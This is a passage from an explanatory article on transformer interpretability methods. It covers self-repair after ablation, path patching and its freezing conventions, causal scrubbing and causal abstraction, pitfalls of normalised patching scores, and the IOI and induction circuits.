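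Over about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, adjacent layers in the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families had an average similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart were mostly at right angles or reinforced each other. The opposition between adjacent layers was strongest in the first two thirds of each model, and the MLPs seemed to do most of the correcting. In OLMo 7B, the opposition was absent early in training and began to appear about a fifth of the way through, so it is learned rather than a consequence of the architecture.

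A negative similarity doesn't prove that one layer responds to the other, so Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution up or down in the input to the next. The next layer's opposition grew and shrank almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution, most clearly in early layers. A pure eraser like head D would only stop removing the contribution, so this reversal looks more like the behaviour of head C. Patrawala and colleagues caution that the reversal may come from a separate repair mechanism, and that removing a whole layer's contribution puts the model in a state it would never normally reach.

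Patrawala and colleagues also calculated how the next layer reacts to small changes along different directions. Along many of the strongest directions in the previous layer's output, the reaction was close to −1, so the next layer cancelled the change almost completely. Along others it was around 0.5, so the next layer added about half as much again. The correction is therefore selective. They suggest that a layer produces several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this explanation.

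These findings support McGrath and colleagues' claim that some layers erase what earlier layers write. Their claim concerned late MLPs that lower the logit of one word, but these findings show corrections throughout much of the model, along directions that may have nothing to do with the next word. They also change how we should interpret a gap between direct and total effect. If the next layer always cancels a component's output along some direction, ablating that part of the output won't change the answer much, and the small total effect is accurate. The direct effect then exaggerates the component's importance, because it includes a contribution that a later layer normally removes.

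However, adjacent-layer correction can't explain self-repair in general. Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic correction in GPT-2, the family in which Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers. Patrawala and colleagues also measured the vectors that layers write, and did not test how much of any particular answer the correction preserves.

### Proposed causes

A language model never loses an attention head in normal use, so it is not obvious why training would produce self-repair. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as a possible cause. This training technique randomly sets some activations to zero, which favors models that can reach the same answer by several routes. Dropout could have contributed to the redundancy in GPT-2, but it is not necessary for self-repair, because McGrath and colleagues found strong self-repair in a model trained without it.

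Adjacent-layer correction doesn't support the dropout explanation either. Of the seven model families compared, only GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi lack this correction, and they are the two that Patrawala and colleagues describe as having dropout in their architecture. The researchers suggest that dropout may explain the absence, but the comparison can't establish this because the families differ in many other ways.

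McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may sometimes break a component, which would reward robustness as dropout does. They call this "natural dropout" and present no experiment that tests it.

Another explanation is iterative inference. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer tends to reduce the remaining error. If an early head does not copy the name, the error remains, and a later head that can copy names may correct it. Self-repair would then be a by-product of how the model normally works. The backup name movers fit this explanation well, since they move names when given the residual stream as it was before the name movers wrote to it. Rushing and Nanda also found heads that contribute less when their own output is added to their input, as if part of the output marked the task as done.

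There is also evidence against the idea that every layer improves the same draft. Rushing and Nanda note that some heads don't seem to have substitutes, including induction heads and heads that copy information from the previous token. They describe this as anecdotal, and removing the top five induction heads in GPT-2 medium and large causes small losses, which suggests that induction heads, at least, can have substitutes. More complex circuits need several specialised steps in a fixed order, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea.

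Ahmad and colleagues propose that repair is the release of an opposition that exists before any ablation. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether factual statements were true, and found one or two MLP neurons in each model that accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. They then moved these neurons step by step from their value on one statement to their value on a matched statement with the opposite answer. At each step they measured the contribution E of later neurons and directions within heads, and fitted a straight line:

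E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 at the original value, −1 at the value for the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between them. A negative slope γ means that the later component supports the answer more as the original signal weakens. Of the 81 testable later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two other values between them, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could affect followed such a line, and all seven had negative slopes.

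The straight lines are evidence against components that stay inactive until the damage passes some threshold, but they don't show that every repairing component opposed the answer in the original run. In the toy model, C and D both respond to the signal with a slope of −0.7, but D subtracts 2.1 in the original run while C writes nothing. Ahmad and colleagues found some neurons that opposed the right answer from the start and others that were inert. The ratio of negative to positive slopes may not hold more widely, because they chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

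### Freezing the components that respond

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the sources of repair separately on the IOI task. They zeroed heads that retrieve the right name and divided the resulting loss of logit difference, H, as follows:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the contribution of the zeroed heads. R is the repair from copy-suppression heads. These heads normally lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict, and they lower it less when the signal is weaker. B is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. Zeroing ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL led to a total repair of 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression contributed 0.32, the other components contributed 0.51, and normalisation accounted for the remaining 0.14 or so.

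Repair became weaker as models grew. Removing heads that contributed 0.5 logits raised the logit difference by about 0.05 in Pythia-410M but lowered it by about 0.38 in Pythia-12B. One reason is that the smaller model had more suppression that could be reduced. Suppression normally lowered its logit difference by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the larger model. In the smaller models, the logit difference read from intermediate layers rises above its final value and then falls. Gupta and colleagues suggest that suppression develops to correct this overshoot. The overshoot and suppression mostly develop together during training, but no experiment has shown that one causes the other.

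To measure how much the responding heads preserve the answer, Gupta and colleagues zeroed retrieval heads with a combined contribution of about 0.8 logits. They froze selected backup heads at their original outputs at the last position, and then froze the suppression heads as well. The table gives the loss of logit difference in each case; a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model | Contribution removed | Loss, nothing frozen | Loss, backup heads frozen | Loss, backup and suppression heads frozen |
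|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

In Pythia-410M, an ordinary ablation of the retrieval heads would make them look useless or slightly harmful. With the responding heads frozen, the same ablation causes a loss of 0.728 logits, close to the retrieval heads' full contribution.

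In Pythia-12B, freezing the backup heads raised the loss by about 0.30 logits, although the direct contributions of the responding heads had increased by only 0.07 in total. This total may be small because increases in some heads cancel decreases in others, but Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested this. Freezing also stops the backup heads from influencing later components, which the sum of direct contributions does not capture.

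Gupta and colleagues also removed the retrieval heads' output from the input to the backup heads alone, leaving it in place for every other component. The backup heads' contribution barely changed, whereas it had risen when the retrieval heads' output was missing for the whole model. Unlike head C in the toy model, which responds to the missing signal itself, these backup heads respond to changes that the signal's absence causes in other components.

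## Path patching: changing one route and holding the rest fixed

Freezing backup heads by hand works only if we already know which heads will react. In path patching, the researcher instead freezes all the attention heads and lets a change travel only along chosen routes. Wang and colleagues introduced the method to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the answer, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any set of routes through a network.

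### One sender, one receiver

The simplest version needs an original prompt, a counterfactual prompt, an attention head as the sender, and one or more receivers. A receiver is a later point where the model reads the residual stream. It is either the query, key or value input of another head, or the final state of the stream, from which the model computes its logits. Wang and colleagues proceed as follows.

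1. Run the model on both prompts and store all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again. Give the sender its stored counterfactual output, freeze every other head at its stored original output, and recompute the MLPs and the normalisation.
3. During this run, calculate what each receiver would be, given the altered stream, and save that value.
4. Run the original prompt once more, with the sender intact and no heads frozen. Set only the receivers to their saved values and let everything after them react.

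The route's effect is the logit difference in the original run minus the logit difference in step 4. Wang and colleagues averaged this effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts, each an IOI sentence matched with a three-name sentence.

Steps 2 and 3 isolate what travels from the sender to the receiver, and step 4 measures its effect on the answer. In the toy model with heads A, B and C, sending a zero from A only to C gives A's indirect effect of −1.4, and sending it only to the final stream gives A's direct effect of 2.

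Attention heads are the only components that move information between token positions, and step 2 freezes all but one of them, so the change stays at the position where the sender writes it. A sender can therefore influence the query of a head acting at the last word only by writing at the last word, and that head's keys or values only by writing at the earlier word the head reads from.

The choice of receiver separates effects that an ordinary patch would mix. Suppose a head attends to "Mary" with weight 0.9 and to "John" with weight 0.1, and its contribution to the logit difference is three times the difference between these weights, or 2.4. If a patch to its query makes the weights equal, the contribution falls to 0, although the head still copies whatever it attends to. If a patch to its values replaces Mary's value with one that affects both names' logits equally, the weights stay the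 same but the contribution falls to −0.3, because only John's share remains. Wang and colleagues concentrated on the queries of the name movers because these heads seemed to copy names regardless of the task, which made the values less interesting, and because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much information about the task.

When there are several receivers, step 3 calculates each one's value with all the other heads frozen. A change in one name mover therefore can't alter the query of a later name mover. Wang and colleagues knew that heads in this group influence each other, so they used ordinary activation patching when they needed to include those interactions.

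### Giving each path its own input

A sender and a receiver define only a small family of routes. To describe any set of routes, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues start from a network with two blocks, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream:

A(x) = f₀(x) + x

G(x) = f₁(A(x)) + A(x)

The input can reach the output by four paths: directly, through f₀ alone, through f₁ alone, or through f₀ and then f₁. Patching the output of f₀ would change two of these paths at once, because both f₁ and the final sum use it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore copy every part of the computation that feeds more than one later step, until each path has its own copy of the input:

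G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If all four inputs are equal, G_T gives the same output as G. A researcher can now change x₃, for example, to alter what f₁ receives from f₀ without altering what f₀ sends to the output.

For example, let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(a) = max(0, a − 1), with an original input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 0.

| Inputs set to 0 | Calculation | Output | Loss |
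|---|---|---|---|
| None | f₁(3) + 2 + 1 | 5 | 0 |
| x₃ | f₁(1) + 2 + 1 | 3 | 2 |
| x₂ | f₁(2) + 2 + 1 | 4 | 1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | f₁(0) + 2 + 1 | 3 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₃ | f₁(1) + 0 + 1 | 1 | 4 |
| All four | f₁(0) + 0 + 0 | 0 | 5 |

Changing x₃ alone lowers the final output by 2 and changing x₂ alone lowers it by 1, but changing both lowers it by 2 rather than 3, because the change to x₃ already brings the output of f₁ to zero and it can't go lower. Path effects therefore don't always add up, though they do for x₁ and x₃, which enter separate terms of the sum. Patching f₀ as a whole changes both x₁ and x₃ and lowers the final output by 4, 2 through the direct route and 2 through f₁.

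The direction of the patch matters too. If we start with all four inputs at 0 and restore x₂ alone, the output stays at 0, although removing x₂ from the original run lowered the output by 1. Restoring x₃ alone raises it by 1, and restoring both raises it by 2.

### Testing a hypothesis about many paths

In this general form, a hypothesis is a list of the paths that matter for a behaviour on a given set of prompts. To test it, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues keep the important paths on the original input x_r and give every other path the counterfactual input x_c. If G_H(x_r, x_c) is the resulting output, the average unexplained effect is

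AUE = E[δ(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))]

where δ measures how different two outputs are and E is the average over pairs of inputs. For a single number, δ can be the absolute difference. For a probability distribution, it can be the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A correct hypothesis has an AUE of zero in the strictest sense, but in practice this would require calling nearly every path important.

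To put the AUE on a common scale, they divide it by the average total effect, which is the AUE of the hypothesis that no paths matter:

ATE = E[δ(G(x_r), G(x_c))]

Proportion explained = (1 − AUE/ATE) × 100%

In the worked example, the ATE is 5. The hypothesis that every path except x₃ matters has an AUE of 2, so it explains 60% of the effect. Leaving out x₂ as well still explains 60%, so the shorter list of paths is the better explanation for this pair of inputs.

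Wang and colleagues change one route and expect a large effect if it matters, whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues change all the routes they think don't matter and expect no effect. A low AUE therefore shows that the unchanged routes are enough to reproduce the behaviour on these prompts, even if other routes could have done the same.

The two procedures also average differently. Suppose a route raises the logit difference by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half. The average change in logit difference is 0, but the AUE is 1, because δ removes the sign before averaging. Cancellation is sometimes useful, as in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' example of prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger. Parts of the model that merely favour common words would affect the answers, but if the data also includes the same questions with "smaller", their contributions cancel in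 a difference of averages, leaving the contributions of parts that hold facts about animals. But errors in a hypothesis can cancel in the same way. An average can also hide a few prompts with very large errors, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest taking the maximum instead when rare failures matter.

All the unimportant paths get the same counterfactual input. Suppose three heads each write the same name and a later step takes their average. With one counterfactual prompt, all three might write "Alice", so the average is also "Alice". If each head had a separate prompt, they might write "Alice", "Bob" and "Charlie", and the average would be a vector that represents no name, which could cause unusual behaviour in later steps.

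Sharing the counterfactual also accounts for paths that cancel each other out. If f₀(x) = −x and the output is f₀(x) + x, the output is always 0. Changing the input from 1 to 0 only on the path through f₀ raises the output to 1, so each path seems important by itself. Changing both inputs to the same value leaves the output at 0, whereas changing them to 0 and 3 could make it 3. If adjacent layers correct each other in this way, a researcher could leave both the original contribution and its correction out of the explanation, but only for prompts on which the two cancel.

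Using a single counterfactual also reduces computation, because the software needs to calculate each repeated expression only once. This matters because GPT-2 small, with 24 attention layers and MLPs in total, has 2²⁴ or about 17 million paths, even before one divides the layers into heads and token positions.

### What to freeze

"Direct effect" means different things depending on which components the researcher freezes. Wang and colleagues count a route as direct if it avoids other attention heads, even if it passes through MLPs. If f₀ in the worked example is a head and f₁ is an MLP, their procedure recomputes f₁ and gives f₀ a direct effect of 4. Freezing f₁ as well gives 2. Both numbers are correct under their own definitions, so anyone comparing two studies needs to know which definition each one uses.

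Recomputing an MLP can also make an effect smaller. If the eraser D in the earlier toy model were an MLP, it would remove less of the signal after the patch, and the measured effect of head A would be 0.6 instead of 2. Recomputing MLPs suits the study by Wang and colleagues, which focused on attention heads and left a closer investigation of the MLPs to future work. It is less suitable for studying self-repair, since late MLPs account for much of the repair in some models.

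A narrower intervention changes a single connection. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, describes the direct effect of component A on component B as what happens when only the value passing from A to B is replaced. In a residual stream, this means subtracting A's original output from B's input and adding the replacement, while leaving everything between them unchanged. Gupta and colleagues did this when they removed the retrieval heads' output from only the backup heads' input.

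Researchers can also freeze part of a head, such as its attention weights. A head's output depends on its attention weights and on the values it reads, and a change to an earlier position can alter both. Suppose a head gives weight 0.5 to a position whose value is 2, which contributes 1. If a patch changes the weight to 0.25 and the value to 4, the contribution is still 1, so the patch appears to have no effect. If the weight is frozen at 0.5, the contribution rises to 2, which reveals the change in the value. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes freezing attention weights in this way to separate routes through the weights from routes through the values.

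*DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing circuits in diffusion models, also freezes the divisors used in normalisation. It still recalculates the mean and subtracts it from each vector, but then divides by the stored divisor. It also adds a correction so that each frozen attention layer gives exactly its original output on the original input. With the attention weights and divisors fixed, these parts of the model respond to a change in proportion to its size, so separate contributions add up. The analysis leaves out anything a component does by redirecting attention.

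| Convention | Held at original values | Free to react |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, steps 2 and 3 | All heads except the sender | MLPs, normalisation |
| Direct logit attribution | All other components and the final divisor | Nothing |
| *Whose Effect Is It?* | Attention weights | Values passed on by the patched position |
| *DifFRACT* | Attention weights, normalisation divisors | Values, means subtracted in normalisation |

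### Redundancy that freezing does and does not remove

Freezing a component stops it from compensating for the change. For example, a backup head that would normally take over after an ablation keeps its original output in step 2, so it can't hide the sender's contribution to the final stream. This is the main advantage of path patching over removing a whole head.

The protection applies only between the sender and the receiver. If the receiver is the query of a name mover, the heads after it recompute normally in step 4. The name mover may then copy the wrong name, and backup heads may respond to its changed output and restore part of the answer. A small effect on the logit difference therefore doesn't show that the sender has little influence on the query. To check, one can examine the change in the name mover's attention pattern directly, or also freeze the later heads in step 4.

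Even when the receiver is the final stream, MLPs and normalisation can compensate because step 2 recomputes them. The MLPs may erase less, and the final normalisation may divide by a smaller number. Both changes can reduce the measured effect.

Freezing doesn't help when a parallel copy is already enough to produce the answer. Suppose heads A and B both write 1, and the output is min(1, A + B). Patching A to 0 leaves the output at 1 even if everything else is frozen, because B was already supplying the same information. Patching both lowers the output to 0. The same happens in a majority vote when the remaining voters still agree. Researchers can find such copies only by changing them together, so they have to think of the right combination to test.

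The output measure alone can create this kind of saturation. Suppose two heads each contribute 5 to a logit difference of 10. Removing one halves the logit difference but lowers the right name's probability relative to the wrong one only from 99.995% to 99.3%. Each of the parallel copies therefore appears almost irrelevant if the researcher measures probability, even though both are visible in the logit difference.

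### Path-specific effects in causal inference

Statisticians had defined effects along chosen routes well before anyone applied the idea to transformers. In causal mediation analysis, one asks how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives the standard definition of the natural indirect effect through a mediator M:

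NIE(a, a′) = E[Y(a, M(a))] − E[Y(a, M(a′))]

Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome under treatment a when the mediator has the value it would have had under a′. If a is the original prompt and a′ is the counterfactual, this is the outcome of activation patching. The residual stream always provides a route around the mediator. If the mediator is an attention head, that route includes the other heads in its layer.

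A path-specific effect is narrower because it includes only the influence that travels along selected routes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that G_H is a deterministic version of the path-specific effect that Judea Pearl defined for probabilistic models. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (2014) ranks interventions by how finely they separate routes. A node intervention, such as activation patching, gives a variable the same value for everything that depends on it. An edge intervention can give the variable different values for different dependents, and a path intervention assigns values to entire routes.

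In medicine or economics, a path-specific effect may be impossible to estimate from data. Suppose a drug changes blood pressure, and blood pressure affects both the heart and the kidneys. To measure only the effect that runs through blood pressure to the kidneys, we would need a patient whose kidneys are exposed to the blood pressure with the drug while the heart is exposed to the blood pressure without it. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) uses the established term "recanting witness" for a variable that causes this problem. In the worked example, f₀ is in the same position when only x₃ changes, because it has to send 0 to f₁ and 2 to the output.

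This difficulty doesn't arise in a neural network, because a researcher can calculate f₀ twice and send each result to a different place. The researcher can therefore always compute path effects, given enough computing time. But the mixture of original and counterfactual values may be one that no real prompt would produce, and we may learn little about normal operation from how later components respond to it.

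Mediation analysis also explains why path effects fail to add up. If we change x₃ first and x₂ second, the losses are 2 and 0. In the opposite order they are 1 and 1, so the loss attributed to x₂ depends on the order. Both sequences sum to the joint loss of 2 because each measures the second change from the state left by the first. Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect when measured the same way. If we instead measure every path separately from the original run, the difference between the sum of the effects and the joint loss is the interaction between the paths.

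### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Path patching locates a behaviour but doesn't identify what information the important paths carry. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests claims about that information as well. Suppose a researcher claims that a certain head passes on which name occurs twice. The researcher replaces the head's input with its value from another sentence in which the same name occurs twice, and replaces all connections outside the proposed circuit with values from random sentences. If the claim is right, performance should stay about the same after both changes.

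Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as the special case of causal scrubbing that makes no claim about which inputs are interchangeable. Path patching needs only two inputs per test. Causal scrubbing usually needs many more, because it draws new ones as it works backwards through the network. With these extra inputs, a researcher can reject an explanation that names the right head but misidentifies its function.

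Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, place both methods in a common mathematical framework. In that framework, an explanation is a simple causal model, such as an algorithm with a few named variables, and it counts as faithful if matched interventions on the algorithm and the network have matching results. Their basic operation, the interchange intervention, is activation patching applied to any causal model. Path patching applies this operation twice. Let b be the original input, s the counterfactual, H the senders, F the frozen components and R a receiver. Then

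v_R = value of R on input b, with H set to its values on s and F (apart from R) set to its values on b

and the patched output is the result of running b with every receiver R set to v_R. The set F is part of the definition, which makes the freezing convention explicit. Geiger and colleagues note that simpler experiments leave F empty. In that case, the change can reach the receiver through any component in between, so a large effect doesn't show that the sender and the receiver are directly connected.

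The framework also makes precise the claim that one component carries a whole effect. If the indirect effect through a component equals the total effect, a chain from input to component to output summarises the network, with no direct arrow from input to output. In the worked example, patching f₀ has an effect of 4 and changing the whole input has an effect of 5, so a chain through f₀ would leave out part of the effect.

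Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing uses the proposed algorithm only to choose replacement inputs and never intervenes on the algorithm. Passing the test shows that the network still performs well after the replacements, but not that changing a variable in the algorithm would have the same result as changing the matching part of the network.

### Normalised scores with a small denominator

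Researchers often report patching results as the share of a gap that a patch closes. For a patch from the original (clean) run into the counterfactual (corrupted) run, the score is

Recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the original logit difference. This makes results comparable between prompts and models, but only if the gap in the denominator is large enough to be meaningful.

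Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this score to study a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions, by whether they came from a top quark or from a lighter quark or gluon. Their logit difference is the log-probability of "top" minus that of the alternative. To corrupt a jet, they replaced its particles with those of another jet in the same batch.

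Over 2,000 jets, the average logit difference was +0.021 on the clean inputs and +0.089 on the corrupted ones. The denominator, clean minus corrupted, was negative (−0.068) because corruption slightly raised the logit difference it was supposed to lower. The largest reported score was +4.25, for L0H1, a first-layer head that Rai and Ganguly describe as the circuit's primary source.

If the score is a ratio of these averages, multiplying it by the denominator gives a change in the logit difference of 4.25 × (−0.068) ≈ −0.29. Patching L0H1 would then have moved the average from +0.089 to about −0.20, far beyond the clean value. The score is large because this modest shift is divided by a very small gap. For comparison, zeroing the same head lowered the logit difference on top jets by 1.49.

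The score is also sensitive to small changes in the clean average. With the same patched and corrupted values, a clean average of +0.061 instead of +0.021 would have given a score of about 10, and one of +0.109 would have given about −14. Rai and Ganguly checked that the denominator was nonzero and had a consistent sign, but neither check ensures that it is far from zero.

The gap may be so small because positive and negative values cancelled. After the block where the two classes separate, the average logit difference was about +3.7 for top jets and −2.5 for the other jets. A clean average of +0.021 would be surprising for top jets alone, so it probably includes both classes. Exchanging particles between jets could then change many individual predictions while leaving the average almost unchanged.

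A milder corruption, which swapped whole jets, gave L0H1 a score of +3.78, and all six heads in the proposed circuit kept the same signs, which is some evidence that the pattern is stable. The patches must have had less effect under this corruption, because the scores fell even though the denominator was smaller. Rai and Ganguly attribute the lower scores to the smaller denominator, but that alone would have raised them. Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs made the model strongly favour the alternative to "top". This reversed the sign of the denominator, and Rai and Ganguly concluded that those scores could not be compared with the others.

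The experiment also differs from path patching as Wang and colleagues defined it. Rai and Ganguly insert one head's clean output into the corrupted run without freezing any other component, so what they call a direct effect is a total effect measured by denoising. Their "path effect" is the length of the change in a later head's output after an earlier head is patched. This length has no sign and doesn't involve the model's answer, so it can show that one head influences another, but not whether the influence helps.

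L0H1 may still be important. With every other head in the particle attention layers zeroed, the model had an AUC of 0.868, compared with 0.979 for the full model. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random top jet above a random non-top jet, so guessing gives 0.5. These AUCs are much stronger evidence than the score of 4.25 that L0H1 carries useful information.

Other studies handle the denominator differently. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which uses the same kind of score for a number comparison task, the denominator averages 10 to 13 logits, so a shift of 0.29 would score 0.02 or 0.03. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) takes the absolute value of the denominator, so that a patch can't score well by making a wrong answer more wrong. For L0H1 this would turn +4.25 into −4.25, which corrects the sign but leaves the score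 just as large. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) avoids the division in its main results by recording how often the patched model still ranks the right candidate above a wrong one. A small denominator can't inflate that measure, but the measure misses any change too small to reverse a ranking.

The proportion explained can also mislead when its denominator is very large. Suppose a model has almost no loss on the original prompts and a loss of 10 nats when every path carries counterfactual values, because it then confidently gives the wrong name. A hypothesis that leaves a loss of 1 nat explains 90%. But an even guess between the two names would have a loss of only 0.69 nats, and with that as the denominator the proportion explained is −44%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend a baseline of this kind when the model is usually right and confident.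 Reporting the unnormalised original, counterfactual and patched values alongside the score would let readers detect either problem.

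## What path patching has found, from two-layer models to large ones

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the IOI behaviour backwards through GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. They first looked for heads that write the answer into the final residual stream, then for heads that influence those heads, and so on back to the names in the prompt. Removing heads one at a time could have shown that many of them matter, but not which head acts on which.

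### From the answer back to the names

The first test sent each head's counterfactual output at the last word directly to the final stream. Only a few late heads had large effects. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, so these heads support the right name. Patching 10.7 or 11.10, the two heads that oppose the right name, raised it.

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are the name movers, and they give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. To check whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, passed it through each head's value and output matrices, and applied the unembedding. The name ranked among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

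Removing the name movers would have hidden most of their contribution, because the backup heads would have compensated. Path patching prevents this by freezing the backup heads. It also distinguishes heads that write the answer from earlier heads that only help them find it, whereas removing either kind can lower the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues next took the name movers' queries as the receivers. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had a clear effect through them. With all four patched, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". These heads, which Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads, therefore affect the answer by steering the name movers away from the subject. Zeroing one of them might also lower the logit difference, but that result would not show whether the head steered the name movers or wrote the name itself.

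S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" and could pass on either the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues used ordinary activation patching, replacing the four heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the original subject but swaps the positions of "Mary" and the first "John". The table gives the logit difference after each patch.

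| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Position matters more than the name. Inverting position alone makes the model prefer "John", whereas inverting only the name halves the logit difference. The position signal seems to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John" rather than their place in the text, because patching in outputs from sentences with a longer opening barely changed the logit difference (3.56 before, 3.57 after).

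The word "John" by itself doesn't show where it occurred earlier, so some other head must have written this information at the second "John". Patching routes into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four such heads. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first and are called duplicate-token heads. The other two, induction heads 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the word after the first "John". When Wang and colleagues patched in these four heads' outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, the drop was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not their positions produced less than 8% of that drop.

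The duplicate-token heads also affect the S-inhibition heads' keys, apparently in the opposite direction. Removing a duplicate-token head would measure only the combined effect.

The last step concerns the induction heads' keys at the word after the first "John". Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend from that word to the previous one and mark that word as following "John", so an induction head at the second "John" can find it.

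The full circuit has 26 heads, including the backups and the two heads that lower the right name's logit. With all other heads mean-ablated, it keeps 87% of the original logit difference. The trace suggests that the model rules out the name that occurs twice, so repeating both names should cause errors. To test this, Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", to the middle of the prompt. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model scored the subject above the right name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned the subject instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

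### How much a simple account of induction leaves out

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured how much of induction a set of routes explains together, which finding routes one at a time doesn't show. They used a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, and 100,000 passages of web text held out from training.

Suppose the text contains "Nathan", split into the tokens "N" and "athan", and later another "N". In the simple account, head 0.0 in the first layer marks "athan" as following "N". At the second "N", induction heads 1.5 and 1.6 in the second layer use that mark to attend to "athan" and copy it. Each induction head would then need only the current token for its query, head 0.0's output for its key, and the token to copy for its value.

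To test this account, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fed those paths the original text and fed all other paths through the two induction heads a random passage. They measured the proportion explained, where 0% means the account does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant. The simple account scored 28.2%. They then added paths in three stages.

| Account | Behaviour explained |
|---|---|
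| Simple account | 28.2% |
| Tokens also read through first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Matches of up to three tokens | 55.2% |
| Copying without a match | 73.5% |

The first refinement adds a parallel copy of the token. Several first-layer heads attend strongly to their own position, so they write a transformed version of the current token into the residual stream. An induction head can read this version as well as the token itself. Including it raised the score for the query alone from 48.7% to 72.6%, and for the value alone from 64.1% to 86.2%. For the key, the refined hypothesis allowed any first-layer head to supply the previous token but excluded all earlier tokens, and the score rose only from 53.5% to 55.8%.

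That small gain suggested that earlier tokens also matter to the key. Head 0.6, for example, attends to several recent tokens, which would let an induction head match a phrase. In "the old red house … the old red", a match on all three words is better evidence that "house" comes next than a match on "red" alone. Allowing matches of up to three tokens raised the overall score to 55.2%.

For the third refinement, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at the individual tokens on which the patched model did worse than the original. Many had already appeared in the text, such as "Newport" in a profile of a bandleader. They proposed that head 1.5 has a second function, which they call parroting. It attends to earlier tokens that tend to recur and makes the model more likely to predict them, whether or not the preceding words match. Parroting requires the head's key to identify the token at a position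 as well as the one before it. Adding the paths that supply this information raised the score to 73.5%.

A comparison on narrower data supports this explanation. The account with three-token matches left about 24% of the total effect unexplained (0.219 out of 0.907) on tokens where induction helps, but 54% (0.777 out of 1.444) on tokens where copying any earlier token helps. Zeroing head 1.5 would have combined the effects of induction and parroting without showing that there were two. The final account still leaves more than a quarter of the behaviour unexplained, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think the induction heads may have further functions.

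### What one route carries in an arithmetic model

Path patching can also test what information a route carries, if the researcher chooses counterfactuals that differ in one respect at a time. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, did this with transformers trained to find a digit of a number in another base. The models have 10 layers and a stream of 384 numbers, which implies about 18 million parameters outside the embeddings. Each prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from zero on the right, and the answer is

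⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the division gives 15.9, which rounds down to 15, and dividing 15 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15. Three models trained from different random initializations averaged 99.83% accuracy on held-out problems.

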